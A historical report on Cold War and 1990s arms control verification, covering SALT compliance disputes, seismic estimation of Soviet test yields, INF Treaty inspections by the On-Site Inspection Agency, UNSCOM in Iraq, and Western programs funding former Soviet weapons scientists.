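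In early 1976 Washington decided to complain that the Soviets had fallen behind, but before it did, they admitted that they had not finished dismantling 41 launchers on time. They promised to finish by June 1 and agreed not to send any more replacement submarines on sea trials until they had. The State Department reported that they met both conditions. The columnist Jack Anderson, citing intelligence sources, wrote that the work was not finished until October and that the Soviets had lied in June. Graybeal said only that they "eventually" got back on schedule.

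Graybeal called this a clear violation of the procedures and the only one he knew of, but he did not believe the Soviets had ever exceeded the limit on working launchers. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking the procedures was at least a technical breach of the agreement itself. McCrory, whose staff had counted the launchers, replied that he was not a lawyer and would leave that question to others.

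The Soviets also complained, and Buchheim said they insisted on roughly equal time. The table gives four more cases from the State Department's report.

| Activity | Complaint from | Explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New silos of an unusual design, found in 1973 | United States | Launch-control centers | The United States accepted this in 1977, after collecting more intelligence |
| Net over a missile silo at a test range, 1977 | United States | The Interim Agreement did not apply | The Soviets removed the net |
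| Shelters of about 2,700 square feet over Minuteman missile silos, from 1973 | Soviet Union | Protection from the weather | The United States made them almost 50 percent smaller, then stopped using them in 1979 |
| Deployment of the SS-19, a missile much larger than the one it replaced | United States | The Soviets had never accepted the American definition of a heavy missile | Deployment continued; SALT II defined the term |

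The monitors found the SS-19, but the United States still had no remedy. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) put the missile's volume at about 100 cubic meters, compared with 69 for the SS-11 it replaced. The 10 to 15 percent limit on enlarging silos did not specify a dimension. A silo 15 percent wider holds about a third more, and one that is also 15 percent deeper holds about half more than the original. American intelligence did not find that the Soviets had exceeded even the nominal limit. The SS-19 contradicted only a unilateral American statement, which Graybeal said had never bound the Soviets.

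### What the agencies could monitor under SALT II

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited the characteristics of weapons as well as their numbers. One provision barred either side from changing the weight or size of an existing type of missile by more than 5 percent (Burt, 1979, *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues*). A satellite photograph of a closed silo could not show a change that small, so the agencies relied heavily on telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits to its engineers during a test flight. American stations could intercept these signals, but the Soviets had begun to encrypt some of them.

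SALT I did not mention telemetry. The State Department held that encryption would violate the Interim Agreement if it impeded verification, and that so far it had not. SALT II adopted this test, banning the deliberate denial of telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification", but did not specify which measurements the Soviets had to leave readable. A list would have helped American diplomats complain, but it would also have revealed to Soviet engineers which signals the United States needed.

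Graybeal thought the negotiators had been smart to leave the wording vague, because this let the United States challenge a wide range of Soviet practices. But he expected discussions of telemetry to be among the most dangerous in the Commission. An American commissioner who complained that encryption hid a missile's weight would confirm that American intelligence used to learn it from the signals, and the agencies could lose the source they were trying to defend.

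SALT did not limit the SS-20, a mobile missile, because its range was too short. According to the Heritage Foundation, American analysts decoded telemetry from one test and believed that the missile had carried about 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel in place of the ballast, it might have reached the United States. The State Department replied that there was no evidence of such a modification and that American monitors would detect the long-range tests it required.

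#### The listening posts in Iran

Early in 1979, during the Iranian revolution, the United States lost two CIA listening posts near the Soviet border. The posts had tracked Soviet missiles at low altitudes early in flight, and a similar station in Turkey was too far away to collect some of the same data. Time's *Spies in the Sky* quoted Senator Joseph Biden's prediction that verification would be "the cutting issue" in the Senate.

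In April, Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, reportedly told the Senate intelligence committee in a closed session that the United States could not fully replace the posts until 1984. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said it would take only about a year to regain enough capability to verify the treaty. A CIA spokesman said the two statements were compatible because much of the information from Iran had nothing to do with SALT. Brown went further and said the United States could verify the treaty from the moment of ratification, because it had other ways of collecting information and the Soviets needed time to test a new missile.

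Turner would not say whether the treaty was verifiable. He called that a political question and offered to judge only how well his agencies could monitor each provision. White House officials were annoyed, and some told Burt that Turner had a responsibility to speak out. Turner had also reportedly vetoed earlier proposals to fund satellites to replace the Iranian stations. If so, he had passed up an obvious chance to use SALT to enlarge the intelligence budget.

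Turner answered publicly on August 1 in a letter to Senator Frank Church (CIA, 1979). He wrote that the agencies could monitor most provisions well enough to be confident that the Soviets could not gain "a substantial strategic advantage through cheating". For the few remaining provisions, he thought the Soviets would find the risks of cheating greater than the gains. Turner was now predicting Soviet behavior as well as assessing American equipment, so he had moved closer to what the White House wanted, though he still didn't call the treaty verifiable.

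The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings* (1979) on monitoring SALT II gave more detail that October. The committee expected the agencies to monitor most numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence, most limits on the characteristics of weapons with high to moderate confidence, and some provisions with low confidence. These ratings assumed that the Soviets would keep to their current practices. More concealment could lower the ratings, even if the treaty permitted it.

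Overall, the committee found that SALT II would help American monitors, since without it the Soviets could hide as much as they liked. It also recommended "a very high budget priority" for collecting and analyzing intelligence. The White House responded in *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) that the findings supported its case for the treaty. But *Panel in Senate Said to Question Verifying of Pact* (Mohr, 1979) reported, citing Senate sources, that the committee had not reached a firm conclusion on whether the United States could verify the treaty. The United States never ratified SALT II.

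### Estimating the size of Soviet nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States did not ratify it until 1990, but it and the Soviet Union said they would observe the limit in the meantime. Satellites could not measure an explosion deep underground, so the agencies relied on seismology. Whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating depended partly on how the seismic signals were interpreted.

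An underground explosion sends compression waves, called P waves, through the Earth. A distant station records their magnitude, *m*, which rises with the logarithm of the explosion's yield, *Y*:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The constant *a* depends on the rock around the explosion and along the path of the waves. American scientists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, so they could work out *a* and *b* there. But the hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of a P wave's energy than the colder, older rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan, and applying the Nevada formula to that signal overestimates the bomb's yield.

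Small corrections to the magnitude greatly change the estimated yield. If *b* is 0.75, a plausible value, subtracting 0.07 lowers the estimate by about 20 percent, and subtracting 0.23 cuts it in half.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed incorrect charges of Soviet cheating on the failure to account for this difference. They wrote that studies had demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s, but that the government did not accept it until 1977 and then corrected for it too little. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon*, reported that the CIA adopted a new method in January 1986 that lowered estimates of Soviet yields by about 20 percent. Panels of outside experts working for the Air Force and a Pentagon research agency had suggested a change. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, opposed it,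 arguing that seismic readings were not a sound basis for evaluating Soviet tests.

Lowering yield estimates by 20 percent can remove far more than 20 percent of the suspected violations. If ten tests had estimated yields of 120, 140, 155, 160, 170, 180, 185, 190, 200 and 230 kilotons, eight would appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. After the correction, only the last three would, at 152, 160 and 184 kilotons, because every test originally estimated at between 150 and 187 kilotons would fall below the limit.

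Gordon did not report how many real tests no longer appeared to exceed 150 kilotons. Some still did, but seismologists generally thought the excess was within the uncertainty of the method. President Reagan nevertheless called a number of Soviet tests "likely violations" in March 1986, two months after the CIA's change, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Offers New Plan on A-Tests*. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, Sykes (1987) concluded from recalculated yields that the Soviets had complied and that the limit had restrained their warhead development.

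Critics had complained about an earlier change of method. According to *U.S. Can't Tell if Russia Cheats on Test Ban*, a press article from about 1982, American scientists secretly recalibrated their measurements in 1978, which in effect doubled the size of the tests the treaty allowed. When the Soviets then doubled the size of their explosions, some intelligence experts suspected a leak. The timing looks suspicious, but the increase alone does not prove a leak, because Soviet scientists knew the yields of their own bombs and did not need an American formula to test up to 150 kilotons.

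### Enforcement and political pressure

Opponents of SALT II doubted that the United States would act on violations it detected, a more serious objection than the risk of missing one. The critical paper *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* argued that the real problems came after collection, when officials had to interpret the evidence and respond to it. If the United States found a violation, it could withdraw and lose the treaty's remaining limits, or build more weapons at great expense. A president who had just spent months persuading the Senate to approve a treaty would be reluctant to do either. Senator John Glenn made this point to Graybeal, predicting that major violations would become "nonexistent" early in the life of SALT II because nobody would want to report them.

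A large radar that the Soviets were building in Siberia became a good example of weak enforcement. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on a country's borders and face outward. The Reagan administration suggested that this one might be part of a nationwide missile defense, but the CIA doubted that such a vulnerable radar would be much use for that. The CIA's doubts did not settle whether the radar's location was legal. In 1989, years after American satellites had found the radar, the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it violated the treaty.

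Politics could also affect what officials learned. In *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*, Garn (1979), a Republican member of the Senate intelligence committee, accused the government of withholding this information. The committee confirmed the narrower charge that, in some cases and for a time, intelligence on possible SALT I violations did not reach officials who needed it. It did not identify who withheld the intelligence or establish that anyone changed an analyst's conclusions.

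On enforcement, Graybeal argued that a government that believes in a treaty has a strong reason to raise problems early, because unresolved suspicions will eventually destroy the agreement. The record is mixed. The Soviets stopped using the SA-5 radar, removed the net and scrapped the late launchers, and the Senate committee credited persistent American complaints with halting an expansion of concealment in the mid-1970s. But these disputes mostly concerned things the Soviets could easily give up. They kept the SS-19, which mattered much more to their forces.

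There is better evidence that monitoring restrained worst-case estimates, at least at the CIA. Gordon reported that in 1985 the agency lowered its estimate of the SS-19's accuracy, enough that government experts no longer considered the missile an effective first-strike weapon. The CIA also found that Soviet spending on new weapons had been flat from 1974 to 1982. But it did not always choose the milder estimate. It thought the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, might carry up to 14 warheads, while the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it probably carried 10.

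### Supporters, suppliers or divided bodies

The intelligence agencies disagreed with one another, partly because they worked for different people, and did not become a lobby for arms control. The Defense Intelligence Agency served the Pentagon, whose officials said that military analysts preferred to err on the side of caution. The CIA served many departments and, increasingly, Congress, so no single customer could easily dictate its findings. It probably came closest to supplying evidence to both sides. But William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, privately urged the president to repudiate SALT II. At the time, his own analysts were reporting that the Soviets could deploy 21,000 missile warheads by the mid-1990s without the treaty's limits, compared with about 16,000 under them. Gordon found no evidence that Casey had tried to change the analysis for political reasons.

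Even after retiring, Graybeal agreed with Buchheim, who was still in office, that the Commission had worked well. Both men were defending a body they had led. Graybeal was blunter than the serving officials, though. He called the late dismantling a clear violation of the procedures and complained that the agencies were wasting resources by monitoring every detail of nearly demolished launch sites. He also insisted that the CIA must avoid being labeled for or against SALT, because nobody would believe its monitoring otherwise. Helms had given his staff the same rule in 1971.

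In January 1986 the CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet yields, which it had little reason to do if it simply wanted suspicion to justify its budget. Its response to a Reagan administration plan eleven months later suggested that it wanted more data. The administration wanted to measure large Soviet tests directly, with a cable in the ground near the bomb. Each country would give notice of tests of 75 kilotons or more and let the other measure them. Gordon (1986), in *Arms-Test Curbs Set Off a Dispute*, reported that CIA experts called the plan "deficient" and wanted a more comprehensive set of measures. Other officials accused the CIA of asking for more information than the treaty required. They argued that the extra measures were unnecessary because direct measurements of some tests would improve the seismic estimates of the rest.

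The CIA stood to gain information from Soviet test sites. The Energy Department, which ran the American test program, would have to open its own sites and feared that Soviet visitors would learn about secret weapons research, including work on missile defense. In 1988, each country let the other bring measuring equipment to one of its tests.

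## 1987–1999: Military and intelligence personnel become inspectors

On December 8, 1987, President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. The treaty repeated the SALT promises about national technical means (NTM), but satellites alone could not verify compliance. The SS-20, the main Soviet missile it banned, traveled on a truck and could move at night. The factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled SS-20s and was now assembling the SS-25, a permitted longer-range missile with a similar first stage. Satellite images could not show which missile was inside a closed canister.

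The negotiators dealt with this partly by making satellites more useful. The United States could ask the Soviets to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base, and the Soviets then had six hours to make the launchers visible from above. Inspectors did the rest of the verification in five ways.

| Type of inspection | What the inspectors checked | When |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Declared numbers of missiles and launchers | Once, in the second and third months of the treaty |
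| Elimination | Destruction of the missiles | First three years |
| Closeout | That a base had stopped all work with banned missiles | Within 60 days of notification |
| Short-notice | That banned missiles had not come back | Up to 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five |
| Portal monitoring | Large vehicles and containers leaving one factory in each country | Around the clock, for up to 13 years |

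### The transparency-security trade-off

The Reagan administration originally wanted much more access. In the first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, it proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of almost any facility connected with missiles. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections in the United States, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended dropping inspections.

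Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) uses these talks to illustrate the transparency-security trade-off. Information that is detailed enough to prove compliance may also help a rival attack, just as monitoring an AI project might later help someone sabotage it. In the paper's model, one state may secretly arm while the other monitors it and can respond by attacking or building more weapons. An agreement must make detection likely enough that the first state prefers to comply, but reveal so little else that the second state prefers the agreement to an attack. The probability of detecting cheating must be at least τ_min to deter cheating and at most τ_max to keep the inspected state safe, so an agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if τ_min ≤ τ_max.

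Invented numbers show how this can fail. Suppose North has ten missile bases and promises South that it will build no more missiles. Cheating would be worth 30 units to North if South missed it and would cost North 20 units if South caught it. Cheating does not pay if

(1 − τ) × 30 ≤ τ × 20,

so τ must be at least 0.6. Satellites alone give South a 20 percent chance of catching a violation, and each base that North opens to inspectors adds ten percentage points. North therefore has to open at least four bases.

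But South's inspectors also see guard posts, radars and communications lines. The agreement is worth 50 units to South, and an attack planned from satellite photographs alone would be worth 20. Each open base adds 5 units to the value of an attack if it reveals little and 10 if it reveals a lot.

| Bases open | Chance of catching cheating (60% needed) | Value of attack, bases reveal little (limit 50) | Value of attack, bases reveal a lot (limit 50) |
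|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 50% | 35 | 50 |
| 4 | 60% | 40 | 60 |
| 6 | 80% | 50 | 80 |
| 7 | 90% | 55 | 90 |

North can safely open four to six bases if they reveal little. If they reveal a lot, it can open no more than three, which is too few to deter cheating, so no agreement will work even if both sides sincerely want one.

States can avoid the problem if better satellites detect enough cheating without inspectors, which is how Coe and Vaynman explain SALT. Negotiators can also design inspections that reveal less. In 1986 the United States began to favor access to a single missile factory, and its engineers developed an X-ray device for the factory gate that could distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 without exposing the rest of the missile.

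The Soviet change of mind fits the theory less well. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections posed little danger to the country. Inspections of Soviet bases would probably have revealed about as much in 1983 as in 1987, but Gorbachev had come to power in between. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives more weight to political changes such as new leaders. The size of the trade-off is partly a matter of opinion, and the military and intelligence officials whose opinions count most may have their own reasons for keeping inspectors out.

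### The On-Site Inspection Agency

The treaty gave the United States the right to hundreds of inspections, but no American organization existed to carry them out. In December 1987 a task force of the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered whether to place one in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency or the Defense Department. The agency had 188 employees and a budget of $29 million, while the Defense Department had 3.3 million people and could quickly provide aircraft, linguists and missile specialists. The service chiefs also worried about having Soviet inspectors on their bases. The task force chose the Defense Department, although State Department and arms control officials wanted a larger role. In January 1988 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create what became the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA).

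The Defense Department thus took charge of inspections under a treaty that required it to destroy its own missiles. It did not decide whether the Soviets were complying, because the White House left the existing verification procedures in place. Other departments also had people inside OSIA. The arms control agency's director appointed its principal deputy director, the secretary of state nominated a second deputy, and the director of the FBI picked a third to run counterintelligence, according to the official history posted by the Federation of American Scientists.

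According to Willford's *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (1997), the agency's first 40 or so people included Army officers who had served in units armed with the Pershing II, one of the missiles that the treaty abolished. Others had been military attachés in Moscow or had belonged to the US Military Liaison Mission, a small team that legally observed Soviet forces in East Germany. People called the mission's work "legalized spying", and in 1985 a Soviet sentry shot and killed one of its members. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who commanded the mission at the time, became the agency's first director. The Soviet Union similarly put a general from the strategic rocket forces in charge of its inspection organization, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

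#### How an inspection ran

Before a short-notice inspection in the United States, American escorts learned 16 hours ahead that a Soviet team would land near Washington or San Francisco. The team named the site it wanted to see only after arriving, and the escorts then had nine hours to take the team there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*. That deadline left little time to move a hidden missile.

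An American team in the Soviet Union normally had ten members, at least two of them linguists. They counted and measured missiles and launchers and compared the results with the Soviet declaration. The team chief wrote the report on the spot, with one original for each country. The chief was usually out of contact with Washington and had to settle treaty questions alone. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*, Lajoie recalls that there was no time to write full guidance, so he interviewed every team chief himself and looked mostly for good judgment.

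Inspections began on July 1, 1988. In the first 60 days, American teams made 114 baseline inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, while Soviet teams made 31, the Federation of American Scientists reports. The American total had reached 245 by June 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989), and later passed 450. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

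OSIA easily passes the first test of whether an organization has taken on new work. It also had an unusually large stake in arms control agreements, because its jobs would not have existed without them. In 1971 Helms had avoided creating such a staff at the CIA. OSIA grew from 241 people at the end of 1990 to more than 840 at the end of 1996, as the United States negotiated treaties on tanks, long-range missiles and chemical weapons.

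### Escorts and counterintelligence

Both governments expected inspectors to gather more information than the treaty required. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* reported a defector's story that Soviet visitors to American aircraft plants had worn shoes with adhesive soles, which picked up metal filings that revealed what alloys the plants used. Before foreigners visited a Soviet chemical depot, workers repainted walls, repaved roads and brushed over the ground so that nobody could take samples. American inspectors would look for unfamiliar radars, KGB guards and power lines too heavy for a base's ordinary needs. A senior arms control official warned that this "side matter" must not distract them from checking compliance with the treaty.

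The agencies also learned a great deal without any spying. Before the treaty, they had estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 30 launchers for shorter-range missiles. The Soviets then declared 82 in operation, even before any inspector had visited one of their bases.

National escorts accompanied every inspection team. Lajoie told reporters in Utah that the escorts would make sure Soviet inspectors "do what they have to, but no more", according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviets had up to 30 people there, outside a plant that had made Pershing II motors. The FBI handled counterintelligence against Soviet inspectors in the United States.

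The Americans at Votkinsk posed the opposite problem, because they lived among Soviet citizens for weeks at a time and the KGB might recruit them. Scott Ritter, then a junior Marine officer in OSIA's counterintelligence office, writes in Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart* that he persuaded the Pentagon to approve three extra counterintelligence officers and random polygraph tests for everyone posted there. By his account, this infuriated Colonel Douglas Englund, who helped run the portal monitoring. Lajoie agreed to take one polygraph test himself and then quietly end the program, while Englund got to choose and supervise the officers. Ritter's story is somewhat more believable because it describes the partial defeat of his own plan.

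Englund's relaxed approach did not prevent every dispute. In March 1990 the Soviets refused to let the Americans X-ray missiles leaving the factory, and three left unexamined. Each side accused the other of violating the treaty. Senior officials flew in, and the inspectors and their Soviet counterparts worked out a solution. Ritter credits the trust they had built. Reciprocity probably helped too, because the Soviets had inspectors at a factory in Utah, and any delay or insult at one site was likely to provoke the same at the other.

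### The Joint Verification Experiment

Nuclear weapons specialists became inspectors in the same summer. The United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about how to measure underground tests, so in 1988 they tried their methods on each other's tests in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada on August 17, and Americans measured a Soviet one at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan on September 14.

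The American method, which the Reagan administration had proposed in 1986, used a cable close to the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed and shortened the cable. Instruments on the surface measured how long electrical pulses took to travel down the cable and bounce back from the crushed end, which showed how much cable remained. The rate of shortening gave the speed of the shock wave, from which specialists calculated the size of the explosion. This avoided the seismic bias that had inflated earlier estimates of Soviet tests. Soviet specialists preferred seismology, and the two explosions gave seismologists measured yields to check their estimates against.

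A cable that close to a bomb might also pick up signals revealing the bomb's design. A 1990 agreement on future measurements allowed the host country to install devices to block those signals, which addressed the trade-off between transparency and security on a small scale.

The teams spent weeks at each other's test sites, and some of the people involved later worked on the laboratory-to-laboratory projects of the 1990s. Viktor Mikhailov, a weapons scientist who took part on the Soviet side, ran Russia's atomic energy ministry from 1992 to 1998. These contacts proved useful, but the laboratories gave up little by taking part in the experiment, because they were helping to verify a limit that let them continue testing rather than a complete ban.

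In 1990, OSIA took over preparations for monitoring nuclear tests. Willford writes that teams from Moscow monitored one American test in 1991 and another in 1992, and that both countries then stopped testing.

### Lajoie's career and the 1998 merger

Lajoie had served two tours at the American embassy in Moscow and was the defense attaché in Paris before he came to OSIA. In 1988 he stood inside the canister of an SS-20, then watched the Soviets destroy some of their first SS-20s. "Until then, I had only seen this weapon system from afar," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *'A Changing Relationship'*. He left OSIA in January 1991. He later served as the CIA's senior officer for military affairs, and after retiring from the Army he ran the Pentagon's cooperative threat reduction (CTR) program in the mid-1990s.

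He moved from military intelligence to inspection and eventually to threat reduction, though he returned to intelligence along the way. His knowledge of Russian and of Soviet officers was valuable in all of these jobs, and he did not have to reject the earlier ones to take the later ones. He came to support inspections openly, and wrote a Defense One article, "Don't Let On-Site Inspections Go Extinct", with Greg Govan, another former OSIA director. Neither man still had an OSIA job to protect, though both were defending their life's work. Thomas Kuenning moved more directly, from director of OSIA in January 1997 to head of the CTR office by early 1998.

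OSIA lasted ten years. On October 1, 1998, the Defense Department merged it into the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, along with the CTR office; the agency that reviewed exports of military technology; a small office for chemical and biological defense; and the Defense Special Weapons Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons. The new agency had nearly 2,000 people and a projected budget of $1.9 billion, according to Harahan and Bennett's *Creating the Defense Threat Reduction Agency* (2002).

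Arms control was only one reason for the merger. Defense Secretary William Cohen feared terrorist attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. His deputy, John Hamre, also thought the department was losing interest in its nuclear forces and that merging these organizations would revive the necessary expertise. He admired OSIA's creative culture but thought the agency lacked technical knowledge. Nuclear specialists objected that their agency would lose its independence, and congressional staff feared CTR would disappear inside a larger body. Hamre later regretted announcing the merger as part of a cost-cutting plan, because people assumed the aim was to shrink the agencies.

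The first name proposed for the new agency was the Threat Reduction and Treaty Compliance Agency, but the planners dropped "Treaty Compliance". Their blueprint combined treaty inspections and CTR with support for the nuclear deterrent and the development of weapons against buried targets. Because the agency would survive the end of any particular treaty, inspectors gained more secure jobs, but its leaders had less to lose than OSIA's if a treaty ended. The agency also put people who visited foreign weapons sites under the same director as people working on ways to destroy such sites. Harahan and Bennett do not report any misuse of inspection data, but a suspicious host country might have preferred the two groups to be in separate agencies.

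### UNSCOM in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had few experts or collection systems of its own, so it depended on governments for both. The Pentagon put OSIA in charge of American military support, which included linguists, weapons experts, staff and surveillance flights. Englund became UNSCOM's director of operations, and he and another OSIA veteran, Thomas Brock, modeled its inspections on those of the INF Treaty.

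Iraq had not volunteered for inspections, and at first it had a lot to hide. Ritter writes that in March 1992 it admitted keeping nearly 100 undeclared ballistic missiles. It concealed most of its biological program for several more years. Inspectors would have missed all this if they had visited only declared sites, so they needed to know how Iraq was moving and hiding its weapons. Officials told Time that this was why the inspectors gradually turned from monitoring to spying.

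Ritter, who joined UNSCOM in 1991 to give it some intelligence capability of its own, blames the CIA. He says the agency tried to turn UNSCOM into a tool for collecting intelligence, called the OSIA veterans the "INF Mafia" and forced Brock out. He was a party to these quarrels, so his account is only one side of them.

Reports in early 1999 described two eavesdropping operations. The Clinton administration confirmed the first, which intercepted the Iraqi security services' coded radio messages, and said it had worked with UNSCOM to find hidden weapons. In January, officials acknowledged receiving intelligence on Iraq from the inspectors, but called it a byproduct of their mission and denied that the aim was to overthrow Saddam Hussein, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999).

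The second operation is harder to defend. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi weapons plants, and in 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send the pictures to its Baghdad headquarters. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarizes a Washington Post report that the technicians also hid antennas in this equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Citing government employees and classified documents, Gellman (1999) wrote in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* that UNSCOM neither authorized this collection nor benefited from it. According to CBS News, a White House spokesman replied that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but he would not say whether UNSCOM had known.

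Iraq's leaders had good reason to worry about what inspectors might learn, because the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The Special Security Office, which concealed Iraq's weapons programs, also protected Saddam personally, so an inspector investigating how it hid documents might also learn how it guarded him. His palaces were large enough to contain weapons work, but he lived in them. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. According to Arms Control Today, newspapers reported that information gained through UNSCOM was used to help choose the targets.

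The main evidence of the effect on access is that almost all the visits Iraq blocked were to places connected with Saddam's security. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether granting a request would endanger the regime. These recordings are better evidence than Iraq's public complaints about spying, which could have been an excuse. They also help explain why Iraq kept obstructing inspections after suspending its weapons programs, which it had done by 1996. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq still had weapons.

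The press reports of 1999 made it much harder for UNSCOM to recover, though they cannot have caused obstruction that began years earlier. UNSCOM's inspectors had left just before the bombing and never returned, and the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission in December 1999.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq could have accepted complete inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their conclusion assumes that the United States would have settled for disarmament. If its real aim was a new government in Iraq, as Ritter believes, then even perfect inspections might not have satisfied it.

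Iraq also could not respond with inspections of its own, because it had no inspectors in the United States. The only access it could restrict was UNSCOM's. A Soviet official who thought the Americans at Votkinsk were abusing their access could obstruct them there and also send Soviet inspectors to an American base.

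## 1991–1998: Jobs for former Soviet weapons scientists

INF Treaty inspectors worked for the governments that sent them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments also started paying scientists who worked for someone else and had designed Soviet nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The governments hoped that scientists who could earn a living at home would not sell what they knew to a country like Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

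### Lost pay and the fear of recruitment

*Toxic Archipelago* (Smithson, 1999) describes the guaranteed housing, good health care and long vacations that Soviet chemical and biological weapons specialists enjoyed. Those who worked with dangerous pathogens earned about twice as much as other Soviet citizens. Much of this disappeared in 1992. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), a review that the Pentagon had requested, reports that by 1995 or 1996 a mid-level researcher at a Russian institute earned about $100 a month, often paid months late. The table gives some of the review's other figures.

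| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers at Russian institutes | Close to 1 million (1991) | 650,000 to 750,000 (1994) |
| Staff of Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons design center in a closed city | About 25,000 (1980s) | About 20,000 (1996) |
| Staff of the Institute for Applied Microbiology at Obolensk, part of the biological weapons program | About 2,700 (1991) | 1,350 (1996) |
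| Salaries as a share of spending at the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St. Petersburg | 25% (1991) | 65% (1995) |

Arzamas-16 had lost about three-quarters of its state funding but hardly any of its scientists, because most of the drop in staff came from privatizing services. The Ioffe Institute spent 40 to 50 percent of its budget on research and equipment in 1991 and 5 to 7 percent in 1995, so even scientists who still had jobs often lacked the money and equipment to do research.

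Estimates of how many people a foreign weapons program might want to hire varied widely. One estimate was 10,000 to 20,000 core specialists in Russia, plus 40,000 to 50,000 other people whose knowledge could be useful. Senator Sam Nunn warned in November 1991 that the world was about to see either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or the greatest spread of weapons, materials and expertise.

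The mass exodus did not happen. The National Research Council reports that only slightly more than 2,000 people a year emigrated from Russia's science sector from 1990 through 1993, a figure that includes employees at every level of education. Many more left science for business jobs in Russia. But a weapons program might need only a few recruits. Iran had hired five or more Russian biological weapons specialists at $5,000 a month each, according to a December 1998 New York Times account cited in Tucker and Vogel's *Preventing the Proliferation of Chemical and Biological Weapon Materials and Know-How* (2000).

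### The programs and their sponsors

The Nunn-Lugar law of 1991 dealt mainly with weapons. It let the Pentagon help the Soviet Union and its successors destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons, transport and guard them before they were destroyed, and set up safeguards against proliferation. Before spending any money in a country, the United States had to negotiate an agreement there on customs rules and legal protection for its personnel. According to the Congressional Research Service, these negotiations took time, and Russian secrecy slowed them further.

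Weapons designers from Los Alamos National Laboratory and Arzamas-16 began joint projects in basic science almost as soon as the Soviet Union dissolved. Some of the Americans already knew their Russian counterparts from the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment and the test-ban negotiations. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, write that the scientists' visits showed Washington how bad conditions were, but that the laboratories could not provide much money. Other programs later provided more. Most of the totals below come from Parrish and Robinson (2000), *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*.

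| Program | American sponsor | What it paid for | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantlement under the Nunn-Lugar law, from 1991 | Defense Department | Moving, guarding and destroying weapons | $1.5 billion through fiscal year 1996, including early money for scientists |
| Laboratory-to-laboratory work, from about 1992 | Energy Department laboratories | Visits and joint research, later the security of nuclear materials | Small at first |
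| International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), Moscow, from 1994 | Defense Department, then State Department, with the European Union and Japan | Research grants to teams of scientists | 835 projects, $231 million and about 24,000 people by October 1999 |
| Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, from 1995 | State Department, with Canada, Sweden and others | Similar grants | Over 240 projects, $32.1 million and over 5,000 people by December 1999 |
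| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, from 1994 | Energy Department | Research with commercial potential | About $159 million and 6,200 people by early 2000 |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative, from 1998 | Energy Department | Civilian jobs in closed nuclear cities | $7.5 million for fiscal year 2000 |

Ukraine got its own center because it did not want to join one based in Moscow. The two centers worked in much the same way, with a board of member governments choosing among scientists' proposals.

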